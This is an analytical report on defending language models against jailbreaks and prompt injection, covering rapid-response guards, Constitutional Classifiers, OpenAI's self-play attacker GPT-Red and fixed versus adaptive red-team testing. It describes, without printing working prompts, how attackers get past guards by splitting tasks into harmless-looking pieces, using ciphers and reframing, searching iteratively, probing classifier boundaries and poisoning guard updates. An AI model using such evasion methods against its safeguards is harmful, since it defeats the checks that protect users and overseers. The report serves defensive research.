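Fable 5 already had what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. This made a small gap in the classifier less likely to let something dangerous through. To limit the inconvenience to users, Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. The company started with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to allow more harmless uses. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by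 weeks or months.

### Finding the attacks that succeed

RapidResponseBench gives the defender confirmed jailbreaks, but a real developer has to find them. Peng and colleagues assumed that a system can recognise harmful replies afterwards, even if checking every reply before the user sees it would be too slow or expensive. This is plausible because a monitor that runs later can be larger and take more time than a guard that must act immediately. Its false alarms also take up an analyst's time rather than interrupting a user.

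Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting each successful use of a jailbreak, independently of the others. Its chance of detecting at least one use is then 23% after five uses and 90% after 45. So even a weak monitor will probably catch a popular jailbreak, but it may well miss a private one that someone uses only a few times. The real chances are probably lower, because a monitor that misses one use of a jailbreak will tend to miss the others.

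Developers therefore look for jailbreaks in several other ways. Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the company would make its biology jailbreak programme ongoing and raise the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Rewards help most when honest researchers find the same attacks as criminals, but sooner. The report that led to the Fable 5 update came from researchers at another company, not from Anthropic's own monitoring.

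A developer may also have to check whether a reported jailbreak is real. In another case involving Fable 5, a researcher published examples of an apparent jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A developer that generates thousands of variants from a mistaken report could train its guard to block harmless requests.

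In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and Chow (2025) suggest recognising universal jailbreaks by what they do. Their monitor checks whether a text can get models to respond to requests already known to be harmful. The text doesn't have to resemble an earlier jailbreak, so the monitor can find a new family that an ordinary classifier would miss. It is less suited to jailbreaks that work for only one question.

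Another option is a guard that treats unfamiliar requests as possible attacks and learns from what it finds, as *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes. Llama Guard blocked as few as 12% of attacks that used methods absent from its training. The adaptive guard flagged 96% of such attacks as unfamiliar and blocked all of them after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed. On a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged requests that are attacks, the adaptive guard scored 85% on familiar data after adapting, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. In ordinary traffic, however, most unfamiliar requests will come from people with harmless but unusual interests, so a developer would need to check flagged requests before training on them.

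### When one success is already too many

Blocking a jailbreak doesn't undo the harmful replies the model has already given. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single reply can directly cause great harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs a long series of replies, or when people tend to try a jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer then has time to act.

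Anthropic relied on such an argument when addressing the risk of biological and similar weapons. Its 2025 safeguards report assumes that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a project takes 30 days and each jailbreak works for five days, the attacker needs about six jailbreaks in a row.

The protection depends on whether the attacker has to spread questions over the whole project, since someone can ask dozens in an afternoon. If later questions depend on what went wrong in the laboratory, the attacker has to come back after the jailbreak has stopped working. But one short opening may be enough for an attacker who can ask for a complete plan and the likely mistakes at the start. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say with confidence how likely this second case is, and it claims less protection against it.

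The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. In the simulated attacks described earlier, Anvil first succeeded after 0.5 to 3.5 hours, far less time than a developer normally needs to find and block a jailbreak. A real operation would involve more than a simulated one, but an attacker would still have plenty of opportunity if the developer took several days to respond.

One answer is to respond faster to the most severe jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic and several partners proposed four criteria for judging severity: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic would start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

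Even with such criteria, people can disagree about the facts. Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreak as narrow and said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. According to CNAS, the government took the report seriously because it came from a partner it considered highly credible. CNAS recommends that government bodies reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants on several models before deciding how to respond. The possible responses it lists range from updating the safeguard to cutting off public access.

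### How closely the test attacks resemble later ones

The researchers who wrote the altered strategies in RapidResponseBench also knew the originals, and most of their changes were simple. Attackers who have just been blocked may try harder and change more. The 93.6% reduction could therefore overstate how well a guard will perform against the next version of an attack.

Anthropic ran a more realistic test with about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier version of its classifiers. It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a guard on those variants. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. People wrote these prompts to get past a real safeguard, so they are better evidence than alterations that researchers chose in advance.

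The split by date still leaves two reasons for caution. The same testers may have written attacks in both halves and kept using the same ideas, which would make the later attacks easier to predict. The testers also wrote all their prompts before the updated guard existed, so the test shows only how well the guard would have handled the later attacks if nobody had reacted to the update.

Evidence from a wider range of attacks suggests that jailbreaks change slowly enough for updates to keep up. Piet and Chow found that detectors trained at one point in time eventually failed against newer jailbreaks. Retraining their detector every week reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million requests, the retrained detector would miss fewer than one attack on average and wrongly flag about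 1,000 harmless requests.

The weekly updates retrained the detector on its own labels, so they needed no new human labeling. This works as long as each new jailbreak looks enough like an earlier one for the detector to label it correctly. If the detector labels an entirely new family of jailbreaks as harmless, retraining reinforces the error. This is a good reason to combine self-training with a monitor that tests what a text does.

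### Attackers who know about the response

An attacker who expects a rapid response can keep a jailbreak private and use it sparingly, which makes detection less likely. The attacker can also prepare several unrelated jailbreaks and switch to the next when one stops working. The guard then has to respond to each family separately, and generating variants of one gives little protection against the others unless they share mechanisms.

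Peng and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers might exploit the response system itself, and called for research on this risk. Their benchmark doesn't include such attackers. One way to include them is to let testers attack again after every update. OpenAI did this with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks against prototype biology safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again.

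*CAITLYN* (2026) describes a similar experiment on prompt injection, with a system that writes new detection rules as attacks appear. The attacker could read the rules and had up to five tries to rewrite each of 113 attacks that the rules had blocked. Fifty of the attacks depended on a fixed piece of text that the rules detected, so rewriting couldn't help. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got through. The researchers then had the system update its rules using those 38 attacks, which they say closed the gaps quickly and with little disruption to ordinary use.

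The 38 successes are 34% of all the blocked attacks but 60% of those that the attacker could usefully rewrite. An update can therefore look strong mainly because many attacks contain parts that can't change. Jailbreaks may have fewer such parts than prompt injections, since a person can usually express a harmful request in many ways. The experiment also gave the system one more update without letting the attacker respond to it, so it doesn't show whether the gaps shrink over many rounds.

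According to *DARWIN* (2026), well-known open guards learn from fixed data sets and don't change after deployment. A company that installs one and never retrains it gets no benefit from rapid response, and an attacker can keep looking for weaknesses in the same guard as long as it is in use.

Updating the guard also creates a risk, because the guard learns from text that attackers wrote. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can corrupt the update process and make the resulting guard unreliable, although one defence prevented this in the case tested. Developers should therefore treat every collected jailbreak as untrusted, and test each new guard on earlier attacks and a wide range of harmless requests before using it. They should also keep the previous guard available so they can switch back quickly if the new one works poorly. Testing delays the update,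 and the original jailbreak remains usable in the meantime.

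## Training safeguards on generated attacks before release

A developer can also generate attacks and train safeguards on them before release, whereas rapid response begins after a jailbreak has succeeded. Anthropic did this with Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate guards that leave the language model unchanged. OpenAI instead trained the language model itself on attacks generated by GPT-Red, an attacker model that had learned by competing against other models.

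### Building a guard from written rules

In Anthropic's method, a constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language about what a guard should block and what it should allow. In 2025, Anthropic described how to turn such a list into an input guard and an output guard:

1. Researchers write the rules. Those for chemical weapons restrict help with purifying controlled chemicals, for example, and allow explanations of school chemistry.
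2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. A program rewrites these examples without changing their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them and puts them into the styles of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several styles.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks for the forbidden requests.
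5. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations.
6. They fine-tune both guards on the collected examples and set the thresholds to keep the benign refusal rate within a limit.

Step 4 starts from descriptions of many techniques, whereas jailbreak proliferation starts from one observed attack. A generated attack can drift until it is no longer a harmful request, which leaves the guard training on a wrong label. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping only attacks that produce a harmful reply from a model that has not been trained to refuse.

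The rules about harmless topics also help the guards catch attacks. Including them improved robustness by more than 40% in one of Anthropic's experiments. A guard trained on many examples of harmless chemistry gives such requests lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

The output guard computes a new score after each token and cuts the reply off once a score passes the threshold. This lets users read a reply while the model is still writing it, but the guard may act too late. On Anthropic's generated attacks, the user would have seen harmful detail before the cutoff in about 1.2% of attempts.

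### Tests of the 2025 guards

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as answers from a model without refusal training. None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions, though nine covered more than six. When Anthropic required the same level of detail as the unrestricted model's answers, no report covered more than five.

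The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it in that form. The scoring was flawed too, because many of the best reports earned points for technical detail that gave little dangerous help. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak had benefited from a software error that let users see some text after the output guard had flagged it.

Anthropic then replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different sets of safeguards. About 14% of attempts succeeded with refusal training alone, 2% with an input guard added and 0.5% with both guards.

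An improved version of the guards had to block information about chemical weapons while refusing fewer ordinary requests. On 10,000 generated attacks, the success rate per attempt fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the guards, according to Anthropic's announcement. Some of the attacks used techniques absent from the guards' training, and no single way of rewriting a request worked for all ten test questions.

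Anthropic had discarded attacks that failed even on a model without refusal training, which left a set in which successes were common. The 86% therefore doesn't show that most jailbreak attempts on that model succeeded. On the prompts that human testers wrote, the rate with refusal training alone was only 14%.

The improvement also isn't evidence that step 4 works. Anthropic trained the prototype on the model-written attacks and found that they helped, but left them out when training the improved version. The same process had produced supposedly harmless examples that were too close to the restricted topics, which made the training labels less reliable. The guards that cut the success rate to 4.4% had therefore learned from the written rules and from examples rewritten in known styles. More kinds of rewriting, more training data and larger models generally made the guards more robust.

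The 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier came from these improved guards, and equals about 19 more refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations. The guards blocked far more in specialised subjects, including 26% of the chemistry questions in a very hard science test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Reading the request and the reply together

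Guards that check requests and replies separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. In the 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic replaced them with an exchange guard, which checks each part of the reply in the context of the request. Attackers can still try to disguise the whole exchange, but this often makes the model's answers worse. Two attacks that disguised replies lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

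An exchange guard alone cost 50% more to run than the separate guards, so Anthropic added a cheaper first stage. The final version uses a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the model computes anyway while writing its reply. If a is the list of activations, the probe computes

z_probe = w · a + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high value sends the exchange to a larger guard, which computes its own score, and the system then combines the two:

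z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

The probe and the larger guard make less similar mistakes than two ordinary guards do, so combining them catches more attacks than either catches alone. The probe can also raise many false alarms without bothering users, because a second stage checks the exchanges it flags more closely. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, but the full system flagged only 0.05% for refusal.

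Human testers attacked four versions. In the table, an attack counts as a jailbreak if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| Version | Jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (separate guards = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange guard | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
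| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. Testers found 14 jailbreaks in the separate guards and the final version combined. If the two had been equally easy to break per attempt, there would still have been about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the final version. In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though, no jailbreak got the final version to answer all eight questions in even half the detail the unrestricted model gave.

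The final version refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Anthropic's newer build of the separate guards. Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Anthropic chose guards partly because training the language model on successful attacks had worked poorly in its early experiments. For instance, the protection didn't carry over reliably from ordinary text to code. OpenAI trains on many more attacks, from an attacker that keeps changing. It had already found and fixed weaknesses in its browser agent using an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes.

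GPT-Red mainly attacks by prompt injection. It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe each round roughly as follows:

1. A program picks a simulated task, such as searching the web or handling email, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a harmful goal and control over a small part of the material the defender will read, such as one search result.
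3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final version.
4. The program checks that the final version stays within the attacker's permitted part of the material.
5. The defender encounters the final version while working on the task, and the program scores both models.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their scores.

The exact scoring depends on the task, but a simplified version shows the incentives. Let v be 1 if the attack stays within its limits, s be 1 if it achieves the harmful goal and c be 1 if the defender completes its task, with each equal to 0 otherwise. For a valid attack,

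attacker's reward = v × s

defender's reward = (1 − s) × c

The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack. The defender also has to finish the task, so it can't get a reward by refusing everything.

Wallace and colleagues compared training the attacker and defender together with training the defender against fixed attackers. One fixed attacker wrote attacks without testing them, and another could test and revise them. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker was also learning. This is good evidence for joint training, although the defender was a smaller model and the test covered only direct prompt injection.

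When the attacker trained against one defender, it often ended up producing only a narrow range of attacks. Training against several encouraged it to search for each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6 itself. It then stopped training GPT-Red and used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training.

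### GPT-Red's results

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

Some of this lead probably comes from testing drafts. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers with a single attack per scenario. It did much better when it could query the target and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models performed similarly on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

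GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red's attacks far better than earlier models did, but the results vary widely between tests.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the 2025 competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |

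The third row reports a deliberately difficult test. Wallace and colleagues sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some data sets and all coding tasks out of training. Scoring errors may account for some of the failures. Even so, the 0.05% figure would be a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 handles attacks unlike those in its training.

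OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer just by doing less. It reports no loss of ordinary capabilities and attributes the safety gains to better resistance to malicious instructions.

These results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. GPT-Red trained on some jailbreak tasks, in which it tried to steer a conversation towards a harmful answer. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks that use images, and on attacks spread over several turns. The limited training on multi-turn attacks is a serious gap for anyone defending a chatbot, because an attacker can build up to a harmful request gradually.

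### Whether the in-house attacker finds what outsiders will find

OpenAI hopes each stronger defender will help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next defender. This will keep defenders ahead only if the in-house attacker covers the attacks outsiders will find, protection against it carries over to other attackers, and new training doesn't undo old protection.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red's attacks cover a broad range. It did well in scenarios outside its training, and after practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against a real vending-machine agent. The dispute over who first found one of its attacks suggests that it can find attacks that skilled people find. This is an improvement on earlier automated attackers, which according to OpenAI often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

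Despite its higher success rate, GPT-Red may have missed attacks that people found. At the same success rates, GPT-Red would fail in 16 of 100 scenarios and people would succeed in 13. All 13 human successes could be among GPT-Red's 16 failures. Even where both succeeded, they might have exploited different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. In Anthropic's tests of Anvil, 18 of 54 strategy clusters came only from human testers.

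GPT-Red also works within limits that its designers chose, such as control over a single search result. Realistic limits keep it from wasting effort on impossible attacks, but the training then doesn't cover real attackers with access the designers didn't think of. What testing finds also depends on who does it. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all the questions from the two-stage version of its guards without a probe, but according to Anthropic, outside experts with automated tools did.

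Gaps in coverage can outweigh excellent results elsewhere. Let k be the share of outsiders' attacks that resemble the in-house attacker's, f the success rate of those attacks and u the success rate of the rest. Then

overall success rate = k × f + (1 − k) × u

Suppose f is 0.05%, u is 50% and k is 90%. The overall success rate is then about 5%, almost all of it from the uncovered attacks. Reducing f to zero would barely change that rate, whereas raising k to 99% would cut it to about 0.55%. After release, k will tend to fall because attackers drop the attacks that fail and concentrate on those that still work.

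### Whether protection carries over to other attackers

None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6, which is the best evidence that protection carries over from generated attacks to human ones. Wallace and colleagues also found large improvements on a public collection of human-written prompt injections. A model that had only learned to recognise GPT-Red's style would probably have done worse on both.

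However, people wrote the competition attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not target its particular weaknesses. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A more informative test would use an attacker that another group trained separately and that could query GPT-5.6 just as freely.

The high failure rates on attacks and tasks kept out of training are a more direct reason for doubt. Protection carries over in part, since earlier models did worse on the same tests, but it weakens considerably as attacks become stronger or less familiar. Anthropic's early difficulty extending protection from text to code is further evidence of this limit, although Anthropic trained on far fewer kinds of attack.

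### Whether new training undoes old protection

In principle, joint training can repeat the same cycle without making the defender safer overall. The defender learns to resist one attack family, so the attacker switches to another. If learning to resist the new family weakens protection against the old one, the attacker can switch back. The attacker's success rate would rise and fall throughout, and both models would seem to be learning.

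GPT-Red's success rate rose and fell during training, but Wallace and colleagues found signs that both the attacker and the defenders were improving. The defenders' robustness rose fairly steadily on a fixed set of tests, which would be unlikely if they kept losing earlier protection. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attacker had not just adapted to its latest opponent. GPT-Red's average success rate fell with each new version of OpenAI's released models.

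An average success rate can still hide a weakness that has returned. Suppose a developer tracks 20 attack families, and training cuts the success rate from 10% to 2% for 19 of them but raises it from 1% to 30% for the other. The average falls from about 9.6% to 3.4%, even though an attacker who knows the last family now succeeds 30% of the time.

Anthropic therefore recommends testing whether a new version has become vulnerable to a particular type of attack despite looking better overall. A developer could save the attacks that worked in every earlier round, run them against each new version and report the results by attack family. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after any later training for other purposes, since that could weaken the protection too.

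## Why tests on known attacks overstate a defence

Replaying saved attacks against each new safeguard is a fixed test, because the attacks stay the same whatever the defence does. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises its attempts in response to the defence. Fixed tests are cheap, easy to repeat and good at catching old weaknesses that have returned. But they tend to make a defence look stronger than it will be against a real attacker. The argument for this has three premises:

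1. A safeguard recognises features that known attacks share, such as a phrase, a format or an encoding.
2. An attacker model can change those features and keep the effect.
3. The attacker learns whether the safeguard blocked each attempt, and can keep changing features until one gets through.

A low success rate in a fixed test mostly shows that attackers will have to stop using the attacks in that test, provided that the guard recognises known attacks rather than harm itself, disguising a harmful request doesn't make the answer less useful, and attackers can learn which disguises work. These conditions may not all hold, and a developer can limit what attackers learn.

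### How a replay can exaggerate progress

Attacks are stored because they got past an earlier safeguard, and this alone can make a new safeguard look like more of an improvement than it is. Suppose the old and new safeguards each miss 5% of all possible attacks, and their misses are unrelated. If the developer replays 1,000 attacks that got past the old safeguard, the new one will miss about 50. The success rate of the stored attacks has fallen from 100% to 5%, but an attacker who writes new ones will succeed as often as before.

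More generally, let m be the share of possible attacks that the old guard misses and b the share that both guards miss. Then

share of stored attacks that still work = b ÷ m

The share of known attacks that still succeed against a new guard depends on how many mistakes it has in common with the old one, so this share can fall even if the new guard's overall miss rate is no lower. Guards from the same developer probably share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller than in the example. The developer could estimate its size by retraining the old guard on the same data from a different random start and replaying the attacks. Any drop in their success would come from the retrained guard making different mistakes, so the new guard would need to show a larger drop to count as an improvement.

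### Recognising harm instead of wording

A guard can judge a reply by its content instead of its wording. In the word game, a guard that checks whether a reader could work out the word from the reply will catch both "lantern" and the same word spelled with spaces between the letters, while one that blocks any reply containing "lantern" will miss the spaced version. If guards could always judge content, changing only the surface of an attack would not get it past them.

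Government testers got past Anthropic's classifiers with encoded requests, so Anthropic improved the classifiers to recognise disguised harmful content regardless of the encoding. But the same testers found other jailbreaks that split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless in a wider context. According to 智东西, Anvil used a similar approach in its simulated cyberattacks, dividing a forbidden task into smaller ones that seemed innocent. A guard that judges each message correctly can still miss harm that appears only when someone combines the pieces.

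Harm also depends on purpose, which a guard can't observe. The same explanation of a software flaw may help someone repair or exploit it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the examples of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 gave the request a different context rather than encoding it. A guard that recognises content therefore leaves an attacker with fewer things to change, but the attacker can still change the stated reason for a request.

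### Whether disguise spoils the answer

Changing an attack may also make the model's answer worse. A model that has to decode a disguised question, and perhaps disguise its answer too, may get the answer wrong. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If the loss is large, an attacker who gets past the guard may gain little.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. They used 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of which hid the text in some kind of cipher. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, with and without each jailbreak. If A is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and Aⱼ its accuracy with one, the tax is

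(A − Aⱼ) ÷ A

The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. In absolute terms, they lost 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The stronger models did better partly because they could decode the disguised prompts. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that correct answers correlated closely with successful decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

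This also helps explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's earlier tests, in which two ways of disguising replies reduced Opus 4's accuracy by a third or more. Those tests used heavy disguises on an older model. Across all five models in the newer study, jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more.

The tax was higher on questions that needed reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mainly required recall. Five tests are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. But in a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training acted as an agent on a longer task, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

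Small losses could add up over a long task. A model that gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time completes all ten about 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 83%, its chance of completing all ten falls to about 16%. An attacker who can check each step and try again would lose much less.

The 7.7% figure may understate how much jailbreaks degrade answers to real harmful requests. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. An attacker without an answer key can't choose as well. Guessing also hides some of the loss, since a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

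However, an attacker can choose a jailbreak that works better than the average one. The strongest automated attack in the study usually got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with almost no loss in the model's accuracy, and versions that evaded the classifiers better did not reduce accuracy further. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right for answering questions. On long tasks, the loss of capability may still give some protection, but there is too little evidence for a developer to rely on it.

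### Limiting what the attacker learns

A developer can also make it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts by hiding the guard's score and the reason for a refusal, and by suspending accounts that keep probing. It can also limit the number of queries, because an attacker who gets three attempts has little chance to adapt.

Even if the developer hides the details, an attacker can see whether a reply helps, and that yes or no can be enough to guide a search. Six yes-or-no results can distinguish between 64 possibilities if each rules out half of those that remain. According to 智东西, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five consecutive attempts to find the boundary between what the classifier blocked and what it allowed. How much effort the search takes depends on how quickly the developer notices it.

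Limits on feedback also do not stop an attack that works the first time. Experiments are needed to show whether such attacks are common.

### Fixed disguises and adaptive search

People were revising jailbreaks before they had attacker models to do it. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks shared online and found that some accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. A test built from one month's collection could therefore soon be out of date, much as Piet and Chow's detectors were until retrained.

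The clearest comparison on recent models comes from a study that Nicola Franco first published in June 2026 as *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*. He later revised it to include a third model, Fable 5.1, and a panel of five judges. He used 7,826 harmful goals and four kinds of attack:

- Tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a request, and a program keeps the most promising for further rewriting.
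- PAIR, which rewrites one request at a time in response to the target's replies.
- One-shot persuasion, in which an attacker model reframes each request once and sees no reply.
- Six fixed disguises, which a program applies to every request in the same way.

The table gives the share of attempts that at least four judges confirmed as successful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
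| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

A developer who tested only the fixed disguises would have concluded that both older models were almost impossible to jailbreak. Of about 47,000 disguised requests sent to each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. But tree search and PAIR together accounted for 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5.

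The table makes adaptive search look more efficient than it is, though, because it counts an entire tree search as one attempt, the same as a single request with a fixed disguise. With Franco's settings, the usual form of tree search sends at most 24 requests. It would need no more than about 280 requests per success against Opus 4.8, compared with 587 for the fixed disguises. Against Fable 5, the figures are about 480 and 2,760. The advantage per request may therefore be only about twofold for Opus 4.8 and sixfold for Fable 5, rather than the table's 50-fold and more than 100-fold.

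Not all of that advantage comes from learning from refusals. About half of the tree search's recorded successes against the two Fable models came in its first step, which normally takes place before the attacker model has seen any reply. Against Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion did almost as well as the full search. Hiding refusals from the attacker would not have prevented these successes. An attacker model that writes a new framing for each goal can therefore get past a safeguard that blocks fixed disguises, even without feedback.

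Some of the rates are less certain than they look. PAIR covered only part of the list of goals, and Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models. He also tested without the output filters and monitoring that a company may add to a deployed model. Those would lower the success rates. But none of this could plausibly explain why the fixed disguises did so much worse than everything else.

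### Revising attacks that no longer work well

*RedDarwin* (October 2026) tested 47 published attacks on 50 harmful goals against four target models, and used an automated system to revise them. The originals succeeded on an average of 18.8% of goals. The system improved 44 of the 47, raising the average to 47.3%. A developer who had tested only the originals would have underestimated the success rate of the revised attacks by a factor of about 2.5.

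But the system developed its revisions on the same goals and targets that produced these scores, and kept a revision only if the score went up. Some of the gain could be luck. If ten equally good versions had a true success rate of 20% and each was tested 200 times, the best would score about 24% by chance. That effect is much too small to explain a rise to 47.3%. A more serious possibility is that the revisions worked only on those 50 goals or those four models.

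To check this, the researchers stopped the revisions and took the five published attacks and the eleven new ones that had scored best during development. They ran these on 50 new goals and added three models that the system had never attacked. The published attacks succeeded on an average of 38.5% of goals and the new ones on 76.3%. This is better evidence because the system could not have adapted its attacks to the new goals. Both groups also contained only the best performers, so the gap does not come from comparing strong new attacks with mostly weak published ones.

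The 76.3% average includes the four models used during development. Separating them from the three new models shows how much of the improvement carried over.

| Attacks | Original goals, original models | New goals, original models | New goals, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best published attacks | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Eleven best new attacks | 91.8% | 85.0% | 64.6% |

Both the published and the new attacks scored lower on new goals, as one would expect after choosing the attacks with the highest scores. Changing the models hardly affected the published attacks' scores but lowered the new attacks' scores by another 20 points, which suggests that the system had partly adapted the new attacks to its original targets. On the new models, the new attacks still scored 27 points higher than the published ones. An attacker who could revise them again for each new target would probably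 do better than 64.6%.

The goal sets are small. With 50 goals, a measured success rate of 50% for one attack on one model has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Averaging over more attacks and models reduces some of this uncertainty, but all of them are tested on the same 50 goals, which may be easier or harder than other harmful requests. The 27-point lead is probably real, but its size could differ considerably on another set of goals.

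When the researchers let coding agents choose and adapt the attacks, the agents succeeded on most goals against several commercial models within ten queries per goal.

### Successive versions of one classifier

Anthropic has compared fixed and adaptive tests on successive versions of a classifier that blocks leaks of a model's hidden reasoning. In the fixed test, it replayed a set of stored attacks. In the adaptive test, it let Anvil revise its requests and counted how many Anvil needed before half of its sessions had produced a substantial leak. The company also measured how often attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded in real traffic. 智东西 gives these results:

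| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The share of replayed attacks that got through fell by a factor of about 79, but the number of requests Anvil needed rose only about threefold. The two measures aren't directly comparable, so it helps to convert one into the other. If every request has the same chance of success, p, half of all sessions will have succeeded after about

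ln 2 ÷ p

requests. Three times as many requests means that p has fallen to about a third. If p had fallen as far as the replay rate, Anvil would have needed about 207,000 requests against Opus 5.5 instead of 9,003.

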